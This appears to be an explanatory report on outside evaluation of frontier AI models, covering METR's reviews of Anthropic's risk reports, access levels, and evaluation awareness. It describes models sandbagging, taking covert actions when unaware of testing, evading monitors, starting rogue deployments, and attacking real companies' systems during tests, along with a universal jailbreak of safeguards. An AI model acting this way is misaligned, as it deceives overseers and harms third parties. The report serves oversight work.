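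Ten business days is also short. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators cited in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, narrowed its assessment of OpenAI's Astra to fit the five business days OpenAI had agreed to, but got only four.

### What OpenAI adopted from the gpt-oss review

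In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so besides testing the model as released, OpenAI had to assess whether a malicious user could fine-tune it to reach the High tier in biology or cyber security. The company tried this fine-tuning itself and asked METR and other outsiders to review its methods.

METR (2025) met the researchers and received a draft paper on the method, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an earlier model, o4-mini, that had gone through the same process. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional tests, bore on catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data the company could obtain. The time limit ruled out slow work such as a long laboratory study. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to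 release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so the ProtocolQA result could plausibly determine whether a model counted as High. OpenAI fixed a fault that had inflated scores and retested all the models. It also added protocols with deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data, so that the training resembled the test more closely. In response to other urgent recommendations, it defined the resources it assumed an attacker would have, showed how performance on one test changed with more computation, and published results for a version trained only to stop refusing requests.

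In the model card, OpenAI listed which of the 17 recommendations it had implemented and which it had not. It counted nine as implemented, while METR counted eight, including five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. The difference may be an urgent request for clear criteria on when a model counts as High, which METR considered only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

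The review improved the tests but left a serious gap, because the company could still decide in private what the scores meant. METR's discussion of this point originally compared the published paper with the earlier draft, but METR removed the comparison because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR hoped that OpenAI would let outsiders examine its thresholds in future.

### The AI Security Institute and GPT-5.5

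The AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber skills and the safeguards meant to contain them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found GPT-5.5 to be the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

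Anthropic had withheld Mythos, a model of similar ability, from the public. OpenAI planned a general release, with safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on many requests. OpenAI said the method worked across the malicious cyber queries the company had supplied for the test.

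OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers it engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. The institute could not properly test that version. The institute's finding about the model's abilities still stands, because changing the safeguards does not remove those abilities. The public has only OpenAI's account of whether the new safeguards work. Transformer accepts that they may be robust and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts, but objects that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute. In this case, the outside test led OpenAI to change the product before release, but did not change its decision to release it.

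Government institutes can do some things that private evaluators cannot. The Frontier Model Forum expects outside help to be especially useful in classified fields, where developers may lack the data and expertise. Judging whether a model's advice on a weapon would work may require state secrets. An institute with access to those secrets can check the advice against them without revealing them to the developer. It can also compare a model's cyber skills with what the intelligence services know about real attackers, and warn other parts of government before a release. These advantages help an institute find a capability, but they do not give a British institute the power to delay a model.

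### Contracted firms and the Irregular cases

Developers also hire private firms to test their models. Irregular, which worked on Astra, builds imitation computer networks in which models can practise hacking without harming anyone. In the summer of 2026, some of these networks turned out to be connected to the real internet. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that models the firm was testing for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta attacked real organisations' systems.

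The Blaze attributes these cases to the set-up, in which internet access was open when it should not have been. The models did not break out of a secure environment, and they generally mistook the real computers for part of the exercise. Irregular published its own explanation on 14 August, along with the changes it said it had made, but did not give the total number of attacks. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused it of wording its account so that several compromises sounded like one.

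The three incidents Anthropic found involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Four of the six came from a single Irregular exercise, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Anthropic reported that in all four runs the model came across evidence that the system was real but continued, so the set-up does not fully explain what went wrong.

The same kind of fault can distort test results. A model that attacks the wrong company has not solved the exercise, so the evaluator may record a failure that is weak evidence about the model's skill. A model with unintended internet access might look up a solution and score too highly. Developers that share a contractor can all get the same error, because the contractor is likely to reuse its networks, tasks and scoring software across clients.

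Suppose, for illustration, that each testing firm has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that makes its tests miss a dangerous capability. If three developers each hire a different firm, and the faults are unrelated, the chance that all three tests are faulty is 1 in 1,000. If they share a firm whose fault affects every client, the chance is 1 in 10. The risk to any one developer is 10% in both cases. But with separate firms, a fault at one might be noticed because its results differed from the others', whereas a shared firm's results would look consistent, and a reader might mistake the repeated error for independent confirmation.

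Sharing a contractor also has advantages. The results are easier to compare across models, and if someone finds a fault in the tests, one correction can fix it for every client.

### Whose models outsiders test

Published outside tests cover some developers far better than others. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on its website. It worked with the developer on 12 of them, all covering models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. No model from Google, Meta or xAI appears on the list, although xAI has given METR access to its models.

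METR is only one evaluator, so this does not show that those three companies publish no outside tests before release. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place inside the developers, and described Google's as a mix of automated tests and red-teaming by specialist teams. Meta had at least one outside contractor, Irregular. But a contractor may share its findings only with its client, so if no results are published, it could mean that no outsider tested the model or that the developer kept the results to itself.

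## How outside reviewers check a developer's safety argument

A capability test covers one model and is one part of a developer's case that its work is safe. The case also depends on how the company uses its models internally, whether staff would notice a model misbehaving, and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic sets out its case in its risk reports, and since 2025 it has let outsiders review parts of them. The reviewers assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and may do so without running any tests.

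### Why reviewers turned to the whole case

Tests have become less decisive. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a staff survey to judge whether the models could automate research. A reviewer can read the survey questions and ask how people answered, although an outside evaluator cannot rerun the survey.

Tests before release can also come too late. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models just before release is not enough, because they can be dangerous before public deployment. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

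Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the material to outsiders, who publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can.

METR, which has done most of these reviews, grades each major claim on three criteria: whether the developer presents its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim based on any evidence it has. METR can therefore find an argument poor and still accept its conclusion. It calls a flaw "significant" if the flaw creates real uncertainty about a claim but the main conclusion still holds, and "critical" if the flaw probably affects the main conclusion.

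### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), its first report of this kind, as practice for obligations its policy might later impose. The report covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

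METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a review that took about ten weeks. The materials Anthropic provided included the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own teams, and sample data from its tests. METR also sent the company an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability, and that it had not withheld anything its researchers would consider essential.

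A checklist like this helps because a reviewer cannot easily see what the writer of a document left out. It still relies on the developer's honesty, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By publication, METR had interviewed only one. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but one interview with a volunteer is weak evidence about a large company.

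The checklist exposed one error. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes their absence less reassuring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had meant to mislead METR, but it might never have looked again if nobody outside had asked.

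METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident that its alignment tests would have caught a problem, since Opus 4 might recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The fixes improved Anthropic's report but also made the original look better than it was. In its next two reviews, METR published separate assessments of the original and revised texts, and advised readers to use the assessment of the original.

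### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found that several supporting claims were weak and needed further analysis and experiments. It also noted mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more.

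METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence to use, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding to release the model. METR's agreement in March therefore supports the release decision less strongly than it supports the claim that the model was safe.

### The review of May 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

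Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could take over the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. From their answers, it concluded that the model was not close to fully automating AI research. Because it treated AI research as an early indicator of automation in other fields, it inferred that dangerous automation was not close in those fields either, and that the overall risk was very low.

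The grades below, with the claims shortened, come from the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
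| The risk of catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was not sure that the second claim followed from the first. A model that did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans chose the direction would fall short of full automation but could still speed up AI progress enormously. METR also thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this.

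The survey's most reassuring answer was that replacement within three months was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A respondent who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result would not have shown that the staff thought the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

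METR was also sceptical that staff could judge the matter accurately, given its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. It suspected that the survey's wording encouraged low answers, because the title referred to the safety level in question and the heading above the crucial question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues.

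Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the most reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and it also classed this as a minor issue.

The follow-ups could have biased the result even if every conversation was fair and nobody was pressured. Suppose, for illustration, that a conversation changes one answer in five, in either direction. On average, talking to all 16 people would turn one of the five worrying answers into a reassuring one and about two of the 11 reassuring answers into worrying ones, leaving about six worrying answers. Talking only to the five people who gave worrying answers would leave four. A developer that rechecks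 only worrying answers will therefore tend to get a more reassuring total.

METR then found a plain error in Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and had in effect counted the missing response as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

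METR could find this mistake only because, unlike readers of the public report, it had the survey questions and could ask about the follow-ups.

METR would probably have rejected the claim that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the claim because its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported it, and because after months of public use there was no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which METR found useful but not sufficient without the outside evidence.

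METR wrote its updated review expecting Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had not answered directly. Given that correction, METR withdrew one significant and one minor issue. The revision corrected only the description of the evidence, which remained as weak as before, and METR still objected to the answer options, the staff's ability to judge, and the inference from AI research to other fields.

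By August Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research, and METR's next review of the subject covered acceleration as well as full automation. The change fits METR's criticism in May, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for it.

The process took nine weeks, from 6 March to publication on 8 May. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review and did neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This made the veto harder to use, because people would have noticed if no review appeared.

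### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release.

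METR reviewed the misalignment section first, in October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out that section's argument as eight numbered claims, some with subclaims labelled with terms such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A reviewer who has only the document can check whether such judgements support the conclusion, but can do little to check the judgements themselves.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and explain that they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a veto and could redact anything, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's checks. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The review was shallower than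 the pilot a year earlier, which used a checklist and written follow-up questions. METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access close to an employee's.

METR had much more information for the November review, on automated R&D. It combined the review with its 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, which gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had said they had not.

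Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a model crosses the threshold when it speeds up research enough for Anthropic to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. METR's best estimate for October was close to this doubled pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times the speed of a year earlier. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests that the inside evidence changed their minds.

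Readers can see little of that evidence. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster.

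In May METR could publicly explain its main objections to a survey, and readers could judge whether a box marked "below 50%" was good enough. METR had far better evidence in November and reached a more important conclusion, but readers had to take much more on trust.

### SecureBio and the weapons section

METR did not review the chemical and biological weapons sections of the February report, and acknowledged it lacked expertise in those fields. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, has done a pilot review of Anthropic's safety argument about these weapons. SecureBio describes a form of review in which an outsider sees all the non-public data behind the developer's judgement, asks follow-up questions and then publishes a conclusion about the risk.

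SecureBio has less freedom than METR to publish. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators. Evaluators in this tier do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish the results. Some control over publication is reasonable in this field, but requiring permission for all results restricts far more than dangerous details.

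A developer's claims about its safeguards need outside checking at least as much as the rest of its safety argument. The Next Web considered the most serious disclosure in the August report to be that Anthropic had not applied its biological-weapons filters to conversations with contractors for eleven months. A virologist reviewing test scores would not find such a gap, so a reviewer also has to ask how the safeguards operate in practice. Anthropic relied mainly on expert judgement to rule out Claude Mythos 5.1 helping with novel weapons, and it disclosed no outside assessment of its non-public evidence on these risks.

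### Four developers in one assessment

Early in 2026 METR tried a broader approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March could start a "rogue deployment". A rogue deployment is a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

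Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its capabilities were improving. METR prepared a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some reports for approval.

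METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

The terms still gave the companies considerable protection. A company could leave without METR telling anyone, up until it approved the use of its non-public information. All four named companies evidently stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and withdrew. If companies are more likely to leave after an unfavourable private report, the published findings will look better than the average for all the companies that took part, even if METR describes every remaining company accurately.

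Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. It did not mention the redaction of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR openly says it accepted this because its work depends on good relations with the companies, which affected both the design of the project and individual decisions during it. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and was slow to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out claims one cannot defend is good practice. But a reviewer with no relationship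 to protect might have done more work on such claims before dropping them.

### When a bad finding would be costly

METR has agreed with Anthropic about the level of catastrophic risk in all five of its reviews. This record is weak evidence of METR's independence, because a compliant reviewer would have agreed too. If a candid reviewer would reject the developer's conclusion in one case out of 20, it would still have a 77% chance of agreeing five times in a row, compared with 100% for a compliant reviewer.

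The criticisms METR made while agreeing with Anthropic are better evidence of its independence than the agreement itself. A reviewer anxious to please would not have said publicly that Anthropic's report failed to support its conclusion, or that the company had miscounted its own survey. Anthropic let both criticisms stand, although it could have vetoed them. But they did the company little harm, because METR endorsed the conclusion that mattered most.

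The November review was a harder test of METR's independence, because METR publicly doubted Anthropic's position on one of the company's own thresholds while Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. But METR still called the risk low and concluded only that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, and its review appeared almost four months after the period it covered. Investors may not have minded hearing that Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research.

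A review would face a much harder test if it concerned a powerful unreleased model and the reviewer thought the risk unacceptable. In March and May, METR drew reassurance from the public use of Opus 4.6, but it could not have done so for Model 2, which the public never used. The developer would also have more to lose, and it could dispute the reviewer's methods. Writing in her own name rather than METR's, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful models would try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. If she is right, a developer could dismiss an unwelcome review as one opinion among several, especially if the evidence for it was secret.

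METR came close to this situation in May. Without its own test results and the months of public use, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and it would have called some of the flaws critical if the answers had been inadequate. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether to let METR publish a review rejecting Anthropic's main conclusion.

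## What evaluators can see, and what they miss without it

An outside evaluator that is free to publish everything it finds can still miss a dangerous capability if the developer has shown it too little. Charnock and colleagues divide what a developer can offer into access to the model, information about it, and time. Computing budget and the chance to question staff belong with time, because they also affect how much an evaluator can do with its access and information.

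### Access to the model

An outsider without early access can test only the public version after its release, when any harm may already have begun. That version's safeguards also hide what the model can do, and query limits can leave too few answers for a statistically sound result. Refusals alone can determine whether a model reaches a cut-off, as they did in OpenAI's test of Astra's tacit laboratory knowledge.

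A helpful-only version mostly solves this problem, but readers who take its score for what an ordinary user could get may overestimate the risk. An evaluator who wants to know both what the model can do and what an ordinary user could get needs both versions, or a way to switch off the filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers.

The raw chain of thought is the model's written reasoning before anyone summarises it. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model didn't know, refused to help or failed on purpose, but the reasoning may show which of these happened. It may also show that the model cheated to get a correct answer, which would otherwise be a false positive. However, the reasoning is becoming less reliable, as OpenAI found when its monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate failures.

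Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't, so it gives a better estimate of the most a model could do. Testing with fine-tuning matters most when users will be able to fine-tune the model, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. METR reviewed documents about OpenAI's fine-tuning of that model but didn't repeat the fine-tuning, so it could not have found a weakness that the documents didn't show.

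Some evaluators also get log-probabilities, numbers showing how likely the model was to produce each word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can have the model score that answer and add up the numbers for each word, which gives the 1-in-1,000 figure directly. This works for short answers known in advance but is much less useful for a long hacking task, which a model could complete in countless ways.

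White-box access also lets the evaluator read and change the model's activations, the values inside the network as it works, and use gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the output. Charnock and colleagues cite studies of models with public weights in which such methods exposed harmful behaviour that queries alone had missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so nobody could say how many false negatives the lack of such access had caused in closed models.

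### Information about the model

Information about training helps an evaluator tell whether a model is solving a problem or recalling the answer. OpenAI knew when Astra's training data ended, so it could build a cyber test from flaws disclosed later. An outsider without that date might have used older flaws and overestimated the model's skill. Knowing which dangerous topics the developer filtered out of the data also helps an evaluator decide where to look for dangerous knowledge that remains.

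Evaluators also need to know how the developer sets the model up. A model's standing instructions, called the system prompt, may tell it to avoid a subject, and an evaluator who hasn't seen them could wrongly conclude that the model can't handle that subject. A correct result can become misleading if the developer later adds a tool or loosens a filter, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". They also warn of "portfolio blindness", where an outsider examines the well-guarded public model while the company uses a riskier one internally.

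Evaluators who can see the developer's own results can compare them with theirs. If the developer got a much higher score on a similar test, the outside evaluator probably didn't elicit the model's full ability. Charnock and colleagues mention a weak version of this check, in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR had to trust OpenAI's judgment of what counted as a contradiction. Anthropic has shared more, including an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR (2026). Non-public details also let METR correct Anthropic's account of its staff survey.

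Information about safeguards matters because a developer can honestly overestimate how well its own safeguards work. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities that a reviewer reading only the companies' descriptions would probably have missed.

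### Time, computing budget and staff

Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build scaffolding for the model or rerun tests that failed, so they are likely to find only obvious problems. Rushed work can also produce false positives, because the evaluator has no time to check whether a surprising success was real. But if the developer keeps changing the model during a longer test, the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluator saw.

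A small computing budget has much the same effect as a short deadline, as the AI Security Institute's simulated cyber attack showed.

Evaluators also need someone at the developer to ask when things go wrong. METR (2026) reports that unreleased models produce many strange error messages and rate-limit warnings, many of them spurious. Without help from the developer's engineers, an evaluator could record a faulty connection as the model's failure. Evaluators' questions can also improve the developer's account, as METR's did when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report.

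More of one kind of access rarely makes up for a lack of another. A full description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) if finding it requires access to the model's activations, and an evaluator with four days can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal results. Log-probabilities are a partial exception because they save time by reducing the number of samples an evaluator needs.

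### AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, each including everything in the one before. The levels describe what a developer provides, regardless of how the evaluator uses it.

| Level | Model | Main information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to helpful-only versions; chain of thought; control over filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
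| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings for tools and data access | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and unrestricted fine-tuning | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

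The levels are meant to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice asks for but does not define. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 current best practice and AL3 experimental. They treat AL2 as the state of the art because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each provided parts of it at some point. They worked from public information, so they may have missed better access that developers gave privately.

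Evaluators don't always get the access described here as best practice. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the minimum for AL1, and SecureBio had four days with Astra, a fifth of the minimum. The labels are also used inconsistently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels but puts the raw chain of thought in AL2. An evaluator that reports AL1 access should therefore also say whether it could read the raw chain of thought.

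### AAL-1 to AAL-4

Brundage and colleagues use AI Assurance Levels to describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company. The level depends on the auditor's access, and also on how long the audit lasts, how much of the company it covers and how far the auditor relies on the company's word.

| Level | Length | Basis of the audit | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
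| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal information, interviews with key staff | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, decision records, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
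| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

At the two lower levels, an auditor may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch deliberate deception. At AAL-4, an auditor should be able to rule out any deception that would matter. At AAL-2, an auditor would rerun some of the company's tests and use statistical signatures to check that the model it examined is the one the public uses. An evaluator with only AL1 access usually has to trust that the two models are the same.

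A high access level doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. An evaluator could have complete white-box access to one model and still know nothing about a more dangerous model elsewhere in the company, or about who can overrule the safety team.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and say most evaluators fall well below it. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's many authors worked at METR, so their assessment is not fully independent, though AAL-1 is not a flattering grade. METR's later 11-week investigation inside Anthropic was closer to AAL-2 in its length and use of internal data, but it focused on the speed of AI research rather than the company's overall risks.

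### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes between verbalised awareness, where the model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, and unverbalised awareness, where it doesn't. An evaluator can use the raw chain of thought to look for verbalised awareness, but not unverbalised awareness.

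Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether awareness of being tested changed the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 model by editing its written reasoning. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions (rule-breaking that the model hides) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. In the first comparison, an ordinary test would have shown just over half the covert actions that o3 took with that reasoning removed. The real gap could be larger, because o3 may still have recognised the test after the reasoning was deleted.

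Anthropic used probes to look for unverbalised awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. To build a probe, researchers give a model contrasting sets of prompts, such as prompts that do and don't resemble tests, and find a pattern in the activations that separates them. They can then check for that pattern elsewhere. Anthropic found unverbalised awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for verbalised awareness. It also used a technique called steering to suppress internal patterns linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

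Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need the same tools. It asks for access to the raw chain of thought, activations and versions with fewer safeguards, and for the ability to fine-tune the model. It also says that if the developer has steered a model to make it less aware of tests, outsiders should be able to do the same. More generally, it wants outsiders to have whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it or that something else would work as well.

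This last demand seems reasonable, since a developer that needed steering to trust its own results can't easily argue that outsiders can do without it. But Apollo Research goes beyond its evidence when it tells evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and always affects the results. The figures for Mythos Preview show that awareness is more common than the written reasoning suggests, but they don't show that it is universal. Apollo Research would also benefit from the access it recommends, and it wrote the piece with AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing.

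The argument is strongest for tests of whether a model would deceive or sabotage its developer. An evaluation meant to rule out biological or cyber skills is vulnerable mainly if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. Fine-tuning may then reveal the hidden ability, so AL2 could be enough for some capability tests where AL1 is not.

METR raised a related problem after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It was partly reassured because the model misbehaved openly. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR said, it could not tell from an ordinary pre-release test whether the model had improved or had learned to evade monitoring. It would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to find out.

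### What could leak

Developers have reasons to be careful with access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyber attack. An honest evaluator that works for several developers might accidentally tell one what it learned at another.

Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of different kinds of access. They found some risk at every level. Even ordinary queries could help someone copy a model by training another on its answers. Permission to change a model's internals was the riskiest, because an attacker could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. The researchers describe their ratings as indicative because some of the threats remain hypothetical. Google supported the project.

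Most of the real cases cited against giving evaluators white-box access did not involve evaluations. The closest is Meta's 2023 release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, after which someone posted the full weights online. That leak is a good argument against sending weights to evaluators, but evaluators can have white-box access without receiving them.

Hurel and colleagues also group fine-tuning, which is part of AL2, with other ways of changing a model's internals. But Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The risk depends partly on the set-up. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers can't plant a backdoor in the model the public uses, although the copy could still be dangerous.

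### METR's two security incidents

METR's experience in 2026 gives some direct evidence about the risk. In February it published a description of its safeguards. METR has six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the answers of the model being tested. It also had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, meaning an outside auditor had checked the design of its security controls.

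In March attackers got in through a personal cloud server that those controls didn't cover. A METR researcher was using it to run AI agents, with an app written largely by AI. A fault in the app silently turned off its login check. The attackers found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the password that lets software use a model. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations use so much computation, and because it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive ones.

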